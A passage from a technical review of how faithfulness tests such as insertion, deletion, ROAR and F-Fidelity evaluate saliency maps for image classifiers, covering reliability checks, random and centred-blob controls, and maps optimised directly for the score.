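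Class activation maps scored best in the tests that used unfamiliar images, whether the tests removed one patch or many. After the fine-tuning, a version of integrated gradients overtook them, scoring 0.25 on the ResNet50. Strange images may therefore explain some of the lead that the smooth, broad maps had, but they can't explain all of it, since Grad-CAM still did well and the single-patch rankings with and without fine-tuning correlated at 0.89. BagNet-33, a classifier that adds up evidence from small squares, scored 0.797 with its own maps, but its accuracy was only 68.4%.

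Cleaner images do not settle which question a map should answer. In the ten-patch example, the wing and each body patch add 2 to the target's logit, so removing any of them has the same effect on it. The score for three maps then depends on the output that the test tracks:

| Map | Target logit | Target probability | Lead over the rival's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bird, evenly | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
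| Wing first, then body | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Wing only | 0.41 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Hesse and colleagues track the logit, and on that measure the even map of the whole bird gets a perfect score. Tracking the logit also affects their finding that, for almost every method, maps computed from the probability do worse than maps computed from the logit. A probability map is partly contrastive, but the test checks it against the logit, which isn't.

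Removing one patch at a time also misses redundant evidence. Danese and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own search, which examines regions one by one. Dividing the image into 16 patches is too coarse to show anything about a small wing bar, but with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to separate well.

### Birds with removable wings

A photograph of a bird doesn't show what the scene would look like without the wing. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem by using birds drawn on a computer. Each bird has the same neutral body plus one of 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. These parts make 2,592 combinations, 50 of which serve as species. The software can redraw any bird without its beak, with the background intact and no hole.

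Half of the training images had parts removed at random, anywhere from none to all five. A bird with parts missing can fit several species, so every species that fits counts as correct during training. The 500 test images show complete birds, and each can be redrawn with any chosen part left out.

Two of the tests are relevant to whether maps favour parts or whole objects. The single-deletion test removes each part in turn and compares the fall in the target's logit with the saliency inside that part. The target sensitivity test uses two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. It computes a map for each species and checks that each map gives more weight than the other to the pair its own species shares. Chance is roughly 0.5 in both tests. The table gives the single-deletion score first, then the target sensitivity score. ViT stands for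 vision transformer.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.92 | 0.59, 0.98 | 0.65, 0.91 |
| RISE | 0.73, 0.83 | 0.56, 0.61 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75, 0.93 | 0.55, 0.78 | 0.70, 0.48 |

RISE and Grad-CAM, which produce smooth maps, scored better than integrated gradients on single deletion with VGG16 and the transformer, but not with the ResNet50. Integrated gradients had better target sensitivity in five of its six comparisons with these two methods. Attention rollout, a transformer method that gives the same map for every target class, scored 0.76 on single deletion, second only to RISE on the transformer. So a map can rank the parts of a bird well without showing what is specific to its species.

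Target sensitivity clearly favours parts, because a map that shades the whole bird evenly would be identical for both species and score zero. It is less clear whether single deletion does. That test adds up the saliency inside each part, so an evenly shaded map would rank the parts by size, which could score well or badly depending on how much the large parts matter. Neither test penalises saliency on the body, because the body is never removed. Hesse and colleagues did not compare a map deliberately covering the whole bird with a map of its parts, so their results don't show which does better on single deletion.

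In these tests, RISE and Grad-CAM did tend to leave out important parts, perhaps because the parts are small. BagNet, which takes its evidence from squares of 33 by 33 pixels, had the highest average over all the tests, 0.90. This is some evidence in favour of fine detail, although the explanations were of BagNet's own, simpler decisions.

Contrastive methods also had trouble. One of them swaps features between two birds until the prediction changes. When the birds had the same pose and differed in only one part, it still made an average of 1.65 swaps between mismatched parts, such as a beak and a foot.

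This control makes the test less realistic. A network trained on 50 cartoon species behaves differently from one trained on photographs. The body is also the same in every cartoon species, so it can't help tell them apart, whereas the grosbeak's blue plumage rules out many other birds.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, go further and control the rule the network learns. Their images contain a letter, a large box and a small box on a black background. By choosing the labels, they can train a network to use one box, both boxes, or the letter only when a certain box is present. They then check on new images that the network follows the rule. Their benchmark, SMERF, compares each saliency map with the objects that matter under the rule, so it needs no masking.

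Ten attribution methods did reasonably well on average when the network relied on one object, though all failed in some cases. When it relied on several, none reached an average overlap of 0.5 with the correct objects. The maps often looked alike even when the networks used different rules. So success at marking one object is weak evidence that a method would find a combination of a wing and a beak. The pictures were tiny and the rules simple, and Kim and colleagues report even worse failures on natural backgrounds.

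### Repairs since 2024

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) returned to photographs and combined two of the earlier ideas. They fine-tune the network once on images with random pixels or patches missing. The test then removes a random subset of the top-ranked pixels, never more than were removed during fine-tuning. Removing only a random subset also blurs the outline of the removed area.

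The test was checked on maps whose order of quality was known, because they were made by adding increasing amounts of random noise to good maps. A sound deletion score should get steadily worse as the noise increases, giving a rank correlation of −1 in this table. The ordinary test here removes the top pixels without retraining.

| Maps | Ordinary test | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
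| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps almost exactly backwards, with noisier maps scoring better. Class information leaking through the shape of the removed region would produce this pattern, because noise breaks up that shape. If so, ROAR gave these maps worse scores for being compact, whereas other studies found a preference for smooth maps. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the dataset and the method. The tests that keep the top pixels ranked the noisy maps correctly, or almost correctly, in every case.

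The fine-tuning may matter less than the test's name suggests. An earlier version, with random removal but no fine-tuning, also reached −1.00 in three of the four rows, and 0.20 in the fourth, Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that the score can be used to find the size of the most influential group of pixels. As the test treats more of the map as important, the score rises until that whole group is included, and later falls. In principle, this could show whether a network's main evidence is the size of a wing or of a whole bird. But the proof assumes that one more pixel from a stronger group always outweighs any number from weaker ones. The ten-patch bird breaks this assumption whether the wing or the body is ranked as the stronger group. The wing alone gives a probability of 0.117, which is less than the 0.468 from three body patches but more than the 0.107 from one.

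*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) keeps the retraining and adds a projection step meant to make altered images realistic again. It reports that, where the true features are known, only its own test assesses attribution methods accurately. Its image experiments used small pictures, from handwritten digits to CIFAR-10, and covered only gradients and related methods, without Grad-CAM or any other class activation map. The test still needs new networks, so it requires at least as much training as ROAR.

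*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) replaces masks with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to pixel values computed to mislead the network. The wing stays in the picture, and no mask outline appears. But this method shows how easily changing those pixels can alter the prediction, not what the network would predict without the wing. It also requires a separate calculation for each image.

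Saliency tests could borrow a control from work on video. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) study networks that flag unusual events in security footage. They describe each clip as a graph of people, actions and outcomes, delete part of the graph, and have a generative model rebuild the clip's features without it. As a control, they delete the same number of random items. Removing the chains that lead to an outcome changed the scores of all six detectors far more than the random deletions did, although both altered the features by about the same amount.

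When they trained the generator to make the important deletions stand out, the detectors' scores followed the size of the change instead of its meaning, so they train it only to reconstruct the original features. The method needs both the generator and a vision-language model to write the graphs, which is a lot to set up for one test. The random comparison is much easier to adopt. For a map of a bird, it would mean removing a bird-shaped region from elsewhere in the same photograph and checking that the prediction falls less than when the bird is removed.

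## Checking whether the scores are reliable

Zheng and colleagues checked F-Fidelity on maps with a known order of quality. Maps from different attribution methods have no known order, but researchers can still check whether a score gives consistent results and whether it ranks real saliency maps above meaningless ones.

### Three kinds of agreement

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) borrows its checks from psychological testing, which separates reliability from validity. A reliable score is consistent, and a valid one measures what it should. A score must be reliable to be valid, but reliability doesn't guarantee validity.

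In their analogy, the network is a person taking a set of psychological tests. Each attribution method is one of the tests, and each image is an examiner who gives all of them.

| Check | What it asks | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater reliability | Do different images rank the attribution methods in the same order? | Krippendorff's α |
| Inter-method reliability | Do the same images score well whichever method made the map? | Spearman's ρ between methods |
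| Internal consistency | Do different measures of faithfulness agree about the same maps? | Spearman's ρ between measures |

Spearman's ρ is the correlation between two rankings. Krippendorff's α compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance.

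The scale is easier to interpret with only two attribution methods. If one of them wins on a share $q$ of a large number of images, two images picked at random disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. By chance they would disagree half the time, so

$$\alpha = 1 - 4q(1-q) = (2q-1)^2$$

If a method wins on 60% of the images, α is 0.04, and if it wins on 90%, α is 0.64. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

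### Results on CIFAR-10

Tomsett and colleagues used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy. They compared four attribution methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They also included an edge detector, which does not use the network.

Their main measure was the area over the perturbation curve from 2015. They removed pixels in both orders and stopped after 100 of the 1,024 pixels. Another measure removes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with the pixel's saliency. The table gives α for the four real methods, excluding the edge detector.

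| Measure | Mean colour as baseline | Random colours as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Adding the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, because it ranked near the bottom fairly consistently across images. Including a clearly weak method can therefore make a measure look more reliable than it is at comparing competitive methods.

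These low values matter most to someone judging a single map, such as a doctor looking at one scan. They matter less for average scores. A method that wins on 60% of 10,000 images is clearly ahead overall, despite an α of 0.04. The rankings may also differ between images for a good reason, since different methods may suit different images. α rose as more pixels were removed in relevance order, so a full deletion run might be more consistent than these short ones.

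Inter-method reliability was higher. For the four real methods, the average correlation was between 0.47 and 0.67 when the most relevant pixels were removed first. But this could mean that the network loses confidence easily on some images whatever the map, which wouldn't help anyone choose between attribution methods.

In the check of internal consistency, SHAP's scores from the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues treat high correlations as agreement, but a high score is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first and bad when the least relevant are removed first. Unless they reversed one of the scales, which they don't mention, 0.77 means that maps that did well in one order tended to do badly in the other. Images on which the model's confidence drops easily would produce this pattern, because they would score high in both orders.

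The average rankings also reversed. The edge detector scored best when the least relevant pixels were removed first. It ranks large areas of plain colour last, and recolouring those areas removes little information. Removing pixels in this order is the reverse of an insertion run, so it is worrying that an edge detector, which ignores the network, can score best. But the experiment covers only the last tenth of an insertion run, when the image is nearly complete.

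SHAP and gradient times input did worse than random with the same removal order. Both methods assign negative values to evidence against the predicted class, so the test removed that evidence first. Removing it should raise the probability of that class, but the probability was already above 0.99 for 59% of the images and had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less, both methods beat random.

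Tomsett and colleagues present these results as an example of what can go wrong with one network, and they advise others to repeat the checks on their own data. Gomez and Mouchère (2023) repeated them in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, using ResNet50 networks, 12 attribution methods and five datasets. To test whether unfamiliar images cause the disagreement, they added masked and blurred images to the training data and used a loss that discourages overconfidence.

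After the new training, α rose by an average of 0.067 across the datasets and eight measures. In one comparison of four masking methods on bird photographs, RISE had the best deletion score on about 60% of the images before the new training and on more than 80% after it. But on car photographs, α for one measure fell from 0.53 to 0.42. Unfamiliar images seem to explain part of the disagreement, although the new training also changed the network that the maps explain.

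### Different maps, same score

Agreement between images can't show what a score leaves out. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) sharpened a Score-CAM map of a bird in steps without changing the order of the pixels. The highlighted area shrank from a broad region to a small spot, but the insertion and deletion scores stayed the same because they rely on pixel order.

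An invented image of four pixels makes the point in numbers. The classifier starts with a target probability of 0.90.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the sharp map | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value in the even map | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Probability once it is gone | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Fall in probability | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Both maps rank the pixels in the same order, so they have equal insertion scores and the same deletion score of 0.40. But the sharp map wrongly suggests that almost everything depends on pixel 1, when pixels 2 and 3 matter nearly as much.

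Similarly, a map with a bright wing and a faint body can have the same ranking as a map that colours the whole bird almost evenly. In the ten-patch example, both could produce ranking A. If the tests favour whole objects, they favour rankings that put the whole object ahead of the background, whatever the map looks like.

Gomez and colleagues add two kinds of measure that use the values. Sparsity first rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, giving $S'$, and then takes

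$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{\text{mean}(S')}$$

The sharp map scores 3.9 and the even map 2.0. The other kind of measure correlates each pixel's value with the change in the class score when the test removes or restores that pixel. For deletion, this correlation is 0.63 for the sharp map and 0.96 for the even map. The even map therefore better reflects the size of each pixel's effect, though neither insertion nor deletion can distinguish the two maps.

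Gomez and colleagues then computed all the measures for a ResNet50 on CUB-200. Grad-CAM++ and Ablation-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM that weight the feature maps differently.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Correlation, deletion | Correlation, insertion | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.029 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.12 | 5.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.016 | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.07 | 6.7 |
| Score-CAM | 0.021 | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
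| Ablation-CAM | 0.022 | 0.26 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 8.5 |
| RISE | 0.028 | 0.18 | 0.57 | −0.11 | 6.6 |

Only Ablation-CAM leads on more than one measure, and its lead on the insertion correlation is marginal. Sparsity has no clear relationship with either score. Score-CAM and Grad-CAM produce the least sparse maps, but one has the best insertion score and the other the worst.

The insertion correlations are all close to zero. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the saliency values reflect the effect on the class score no better than random values would. That may be too harsh, because a pixel's effect depends on what is already visible, so even a good map can have a poor insertion correlation. In the ten-patch example, the wing is the best patch to reveal first, but it raises the probability by only 0.10, while the next two patches raise it by 0.35 and 0.32.

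Gomez and colleagues also checked whether the tests produce out-of-distribution images. They plotted the network's internal representations of 100 bird photographs during the two tests beside those of 500 intact photographs, using UMAP, which reduces data with many dimensions to a two-dimensional picture. When 40% of an image was masked, its point was already far from the intact ones. Blurred images also moved away, but less far. UMAP distorts distances, so the nearest-neighbour distances that Picard and colleagues measured are better evidence. Neither result shows that the scores are wrong.

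### Is the ranking enough?

One defence of insertion and deletion is that they are meant only to grade a ranking of pixels. Møller and colleagues treat a saliency map as such a ranking, and they give a reason to care about it. If the best set of pixels of each size contains the best set that is one pixel smaller, the ranking with the highest insertion score picks out the best set of every size. This condition fails if, for example, one pixel is the most useful alone but two others are the most useful pair, because no single ranking can put the best pixel first and also have the best pair in its first two places.

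*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* offers a way to judge this defence. It argues that an evaluation has to match the claim an explanation makes about the model, and that someone has to justify attributing that claim to the explanation. If an engineer uses a map only to select the top 5% of pixels, the claim is about the order of the pixels, so a test of that order is appropriate.

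But the saliency maps most people see are pictures whose colours show the values. A deep red spot on a pale background implies that the spot matters far more than its surroundings. The defence therefore holds for the tests, but not for papers that use them as evidence for a heat map. Such papers could colour the pixels by rank, so that each shade covers the same share of the image. Or they could add a measure such as infidelity, which uses the map's values to predict how much the output will change when the input changes, and averages the squared error.

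### Maps that ignore the network

A table of attribution methods shows which one scores best, but all of them could be useless. A control shows what a ranking can score when it contains no information about the network.

Stassin and colleagues used three dummy maps as controls: random values, the output of an edge detector, and a smooth blob in the centre of the image. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, none of the faithfulness measures consistently ranked all three dummies near the bottom. With ResNet50, deletion gave the random map a good rank, whether it removed single pixels or whole patches.

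A test can be reliable without being valid. Deleting patches gave nearly the same ranking with every baseline, so it was reliable in that respect, but it still rated random values highly. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of Tomsett and colleagues' checks, likewise calls reliability necessary for validity but does not treat it as sufficient.

A control also makes the scores from different baselines comparable. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* includes a random ranking as a control in its deletion tests of a three-class network for breast scans. Attention masking stops the transformer from using a patch without painting over it.

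| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity in the image | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM's own score is almost the same with black patches as with attention masking, but its lead over random is 0.008 with black patches and 0.176 with attention masking. With black patches, all three rankings score close to one third, the score expected from guessing among three classes. The black value lay far outside the range of the scans, so blacking out the first few patches may have been enough to ruin the prediction, whichever patches they were. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, looks worse than random with black patches but clearly better with attention masking.

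Another control is to apply one attribution method to every network. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared networks that classify defect patterns on silicon wafers. Attention rollout on a vision transformer had a deletion score of 0.211, while Grad-CAM on three other networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they used RISE on all four networks, every score was about 0.1. The gap therefore came mainly from the attribution methods, not from how easily each network lost confidence. But the order of the networks reversed when they used a blurred baseline.

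### Random deletion in colonoscopy images

Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026), in *endoExplain*, tested five class activation methods on 1,000 colonoscopy images with outlined polyps. They replaced the top-ranked 20% of each image with the mean colour and measured how far the network's logit for "polyp" fell. As a control, they removed a random 20% of each image, repeating this for 20 draws. They also looked separately at the 172 images with a polyp score of at least 0.90.

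| Ranking | Fall in logit, high-score images | Fall in logit, all images | Peak outside the polyp, high-score images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.91 | 0.56 | not applicable |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.69 | −0.19 | 4% |
| HiResCAM | 1.66 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.80 | −0.36 | 51% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.67 | −0.37 | 62% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.52 | −0.60 | 55% |
| Centred blob | not tested | not tested | 47% |

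For all five methods, removing the marked region from the high-score images lowered the average logit, but removing a random fifth of the image lowered it more. Random deletion's lead over Eigen-CAM and HiResCAM is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap, but its lead over the other three is large. Without the random row, all five methods would appear to have succeeded. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco conclude that a fall in the logit does not by itself show that a map found the relevant evidence.

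This doesn't prove that the maps are worse than guesswork. If the random fifth consisted of scattered pixels, it left holes all over the image, including the polyp, whereas a class activation map usually marks a few connected patches. Blücher and colleagues found that scattered holes disturb a network more with simple baselines like this one. The network was also an odd choice for the audit, because 702 of its 721 positive training images showed polyps that doctors had lifted with dye, while the audit used ordinary polyps.

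The centred blob does not depend on the image or the network, yet its peak fell outside the polyp less often than the peaks of three real methods. Polyps tend to be near the middle of the frame, so a map's peak can fall on one without using any information from the network.

A control map with a large blob at the centre would be especially useful for checking whether the tests favour whole objects. Photographers tend to put a bird in the middle of the picture, where the blob would cover much of it. If the blob scored as well as Grad-CAM on insertion, Grad-CAM's score would be weak evidence that its map reflects the network. A random control can't show this, because it covers the bird no better than the background.

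### What a paper should report

Rankings change with the baseline, so Stassin and colleagues recommend testing with several. A method that ranks first whether the baseline is black, grey or blurred pixels has a much stronger case than one that ranks first only with black. The breast-scan results suggest also reporting the random score for each baseline, since the same score can be much better than random with one baseline and no better with another.

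Some papers include a control in the graph. *EvalAttAI* (2023) adjusts each curve using the curve for a random-noise map, and Sarpong and Commey plot the random curve beside the others. For smooth maps, a centred blob and a displaced copy of the marked region would be useful additional controls. These controls matter less for maps built to maximise the score, because such maps can beat any control without being faithful.

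An average also needs a measure of spread across images. A confidence interval shows how precisely the average is known, and with 10,000 images it will be narrow even if the methods' ranking often changes from one image to the next. The share of images on which one method beats another is more informative. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) starts with a pilot of 64 images, drops every measure with an α below 0.3, and tests the remaining scores against a random map, image by image. Of Tomsett and colleagues' results without the edge detector, only those for replacing at least 60 of the most relevant pixels with the mean colour would have met the α cutoff.

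Insertion and deletion scores should be reported separately, even if a paper also gives their difference. *Poly-CAM* found that integrated gradients did well on deletion and very poorly on insertion. In the breast-scan study with attention masking, Grad-SAM, which combines attention with gradients, had a deletion score of 0.412, against 0.512 for random. Its insertion score was 0.525, against 0.505 for random, with widely overlapping intervals. The difference between Grad-SAM's two scores is a respectable 0.113, which hides that its top-ranked patches restored the prediction hardly better than random ones.

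## Maps optimised directly for the score

The scores a ranking can get range from those of random maps to those of maps built to maximise the score. If the tests generally favour whole objects, a search for the highest-scoring map should produce one that covers the whole object.

### Five nested masks

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, ran such a search for insertion, image by image. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), picks five points on the insertion curve, where 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the image is visible, and looks for the best mask at each. A mask $\alpha$ gives every pixel a value from 0, which shows the baseline $R$, to 1, which shows the original image $x$. Values in between blend the two. To reveal a fraction $r$ of the $n$ pixels, the search minimises

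$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = -f_t\big(\alpha \odot x + (1-\alpha)\odot R\big) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_p \alpha_p - rn\Big|$$

The first term raises the target logit $f_t$, and the second keeps the visible area close to $r$. The search begins with the 10% mask, and each larger mask can only add to the one before. The saliency map is the average of the five masks, so a pixel fully visible in all five gets a value of 1, and one fully visible only in the largest gets 0.2. The ordinary insertion test then scores this pixel ranking, revealing each pixel fully.

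The table compares the results with those of other methods on 3,000 images per network. Each cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score, both with a mid-grey baseline. VM and IBM are restricted versions of the same search.

| Method | ImageNet, VGG16 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | CUB-200, VGG16 | CUB-200, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453, 0.102 | 0.563, 0.139 | 0.728, 0.079 | 0.612, 0.098 |
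| RISE | 0.431, 0.103 | 0.480, 0.125 | 0.697, 0.082 | 0.583, 0.085 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098, 0.039 | 0.154, 0.065 | 0.097, 0.033 | 0.118, 0.050 |
| EQO with VM | 0.512, 0.117 | 0.590, 0.121 | 0.724, 0.072 | 0.634, 0.054 |
| EQO with IBM | 0.566, 0.081 | 0.626, 0.093 | 0.753, 0.051 | 0.647, 0.044 |
| EQO, unrestricted | 0.729, 0.185 | 0.849, 0.207 | 0.778, 0.095 | 0.772, 0.112 |

Unrestricted EQO has the best insertion score of all 16 methods in every column. It also has the worst deletion score in every column, with one tie. The pixels it ranks first are enough to produce the prediction, but the network can often still make the prediction without them. Integrated gradients does poorly on insertion and well on deletion.

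Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score would not expose the problem. Unrestricted EQO still ranks first on that difference in three of the four columns. On ImageNet with ResNet50, it scores 0.642, against 0.533 for the IBM version.

### Specks instead of objects

The unrestricted maps are noisy and broken up. Zhang and McMillan took the top 20% of pixels in each map for 100 ImageNet images and measured what share belonged to the largest connected piece. It was 76% with VM, 61% with IBM and 2.4% without restrictions. In a 224 by 224 image, 2.4% of the selected pixels is about 240 pixels.

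The best-scoring maps in this study are therefore fragments. If insertion favours whole objects, it does so among ordinary smooth maps, such as those from Grad-CAM and RISE, and not among the highest-scoring maps. The fragments are not evidence that insertion favours discriminative parts either, because Zhang and McMillan don't report where the specks lie, and the specks could be scattered over the whole animal.

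The classifier in the ten-patch example responded only to visible evidence. A real network also responds to the patterns that the revealed pixels form, so a search that controls every pixel can find patterns that improve the score.

Zhang and McMillan write that a map marking only a small part of an object can be a faithful explanation if that part is truly discriminative. They are concerned instead that the masked image may produce the right prediction for reasons that have little to do with the original image.

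### Predictions from a black picture

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* warned of this in 2019, using the term "adversarial evidence" for faulty evidence that computing an explanation introduces. Zhang and McMillan borrowed a test from that paper, in which the attribution method has to explain an all-black picture. They ran the search once for every ImageNet class except the one the network already predicted for black, giving 999 trials per network. A trial counted against the method if the masked picture received the requested label.

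Unrestricted EQO produced the requested label in 92.8% of trials on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and in 94.7 to 100% on five others. The picture is black and the baseline is grey, so a mask with intermediate values can produce any shade between them. In effect, the search draws a pattern that the network classifies as the requested label. Petsiuk and colleagues had worried that revealed pixels might form a balloon by accident, and here such shapes result from direct optimisation.

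The success rates on the black-picture test show that the search can produce a label without any evidence from a photograph. They don't measure how much of an insertion score is false, because the black-picture test uses the soft masks, whereas the insertion test switches whole pixels on. An unrestricted search also keeps its advantage on a blurred canvas. On 500 images, with the same baseline for the search and the test, the unrestricted maps scored higher than the VM maps by 0.194 on grey and by 0.260 on blur.

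### Switching off the feature maps behind a prediction

Zhang and McMillan then tested whether the optimised images rely on the same internal features as the original image. Their probe has six steps:

1. Run the network on the intact image and record the target probability.
2. Set each feature map in the last block to zero in turn, and find the one whose loss lowers the probability most.
3. Leave that one off and repeat the search among the rest, until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less.
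4. Run the insertion test as usual and record the score, $A$.
5. Run it again with the selected feature maps off at every step, and record the new score, $A_{-S}$.
6. Compute the share of the score that survives, $\rho = A_{-S}/A$.

The selection depends only on the photograph and the network, so the same feature maps are missing for every attribution method. A saliency map that relies on the original evidence should lose much of its score and have a low $\rho$.

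On ImageNet, the unrestricted maps kept 79% of their insertion score with VGG16 and 82% with ResNet50, while the other methods in the main comparison kept 36 to 42% with VGG16 and 38 to 46% with ResNet50. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen feature maps in VGG16 left every method's score almost unchanged, so the number of missing feature maps does not explain the losses. The unrestricted maps also had the highest $\rho$ at all three layers and all three stopping points tested. Zhang and McMillan call this "pathway rerouting", because the network seems to reach the same prediction by another route.

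A high $\rho$ could also have a simpler cause. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and the target's logit exceeds the other's by $a + b - 3$, where $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of two feature maps.

| Image | $a$ | $b$ | Target probability | Probability with $a$ off | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 28% |
| Optimised | 8 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 73% |

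The optimised image activates the same two feature maps in the same proportions, but twice as strongly. It relies on no new features for the prediction, yet it keeps most of its score. EQO maximises the logit, which has no upper limit, so it may well produce such excess activation.

The activation measurements partly fit this explanation. Zhang and McMillan compared the last block's activations during insertion with those for the intact image. They report that the unrestricted maps had a lower cosine similarity, which compares direction and ignores strength, than the other methods. But in their table, integrated gradients had an even lower similarity, at 0.26 on VGG16 and 0.49 on ResNet50, compared with 0.34 and 0.59 for the unrestricted maps. The unrestricted maps stand out more on mean squared error, which also depends on strength. Their error on VGG16 was 3.62, about three times that of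 integrated gradients.

The probe is good evidence that the optimised images do not need the feature maps that mattered most for the original prediction, but weaker evidence that they use a separate pathway. Comparing images with equal target logits would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

The probe also works less well on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, where it masks image patches instead of feature maps. On this model, the unrestricted maps kept 45% of their score, slightly less than maps from AttnLRP and SLOC, two ordinary attribution methods. The black-picture test still clearly separated the versions of EQO, with success rates of 99.5% for the unrestricted search and 0.1% with VM.

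### The ClipGrad filter

ClipGrad restricts the search so that it can't freely push the network into unfamiliar states. To improve a mask, EQO passes a gradient back through the network's layers. At each unit, ClipGrad compares the current activation $\tilde h$ with the activation $h$ for the intact image. The main version, Value Matching (VM), changes the gradient $\gamma$ to

$$\tilde\gamma = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \gamma \le 0 \text{ and } \tilde h > h, \text{ or } \gamma > 0 \text{ and } \tilde h \le h \\ \gamma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

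A negative gradient raises the activation and a positive one lowers it. If a unit's activation was 2 for the intact image and is now 3, the filter blocks gradients that would raise it further but lets through those that would lower it. The network's weights stay the same, and the filter never sets an activation directly.

Inactivated Binary Matching (IBM) is looser because it only blocks upward pushes on units that were inactive for the intact image. Activated Value Matching (AVM) only blocks downward pushes on units that are already at or below their original value.

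| Version of EQO | $\rho$, VGG16 | $\rho$, ResNet50 | Black picture, VGG16 | Black picture, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VM | 0.360 | 0.422 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| IBM | 0.423 | 0.458 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AVM | 0.424 | 0.413 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Unrestricted | 0.793 | 0.822 | 94.7% | 97.1% |

VM and IBM pass both checks. AVM has an ordinary $\rho$ on VGG16 but still produces almost any label from a black picture, so a method with a low $\rho$ can still fail the other check.

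The filter lowers the insertion score. On ImageNet with ResNet50, VM reduces it from 0.849 to 0.590, still above Grad-CAM's 0.563. On DeiT-Small it falls from 0.844 to 0.609, just above the best ordinary method, SLOC, at 0.596. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, VM scores 0.513, below both RISE (0.541) and Grad-CAM (0.588). IBM beats every ordinary method on insertion wherever Zhang and McMillan tested it, including ConvNeXt-Tiny, where it scores 0.606.

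Both filters also improve the deletion score, although the search optimises only insertion. When Zhang and McMillan optimised deletion directly with the VM filter, the deletion score on VGG16 was 0.489, far worse than the 0.117 they got by optimising insertion. The filter probably hinders deletion, which succeeds by moving the activations away from their original values. The experiment therefore does not show what the best map for deletion looks like.

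### Learning the ranking with a second network

Møller and colleagues optimise the same kind of curve but report much more favourable results. Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025) had already proposed a method that uses these measures to make maps, although Møller and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had optimised the curves directly before. The earlier paper, *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, asks why researchers use the measures to grade maps but not to make them.

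The method of Møller and colleagues, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce the maps. The insertion score is the average target probability over every possible number $k$ of visible pixels. A few random values of $k$ therefore give an estimate of the whole area, and each value poses a simpler problem, which is to choose the $k$ pixels that best preserve the prediction. For a map $a$, the loss is

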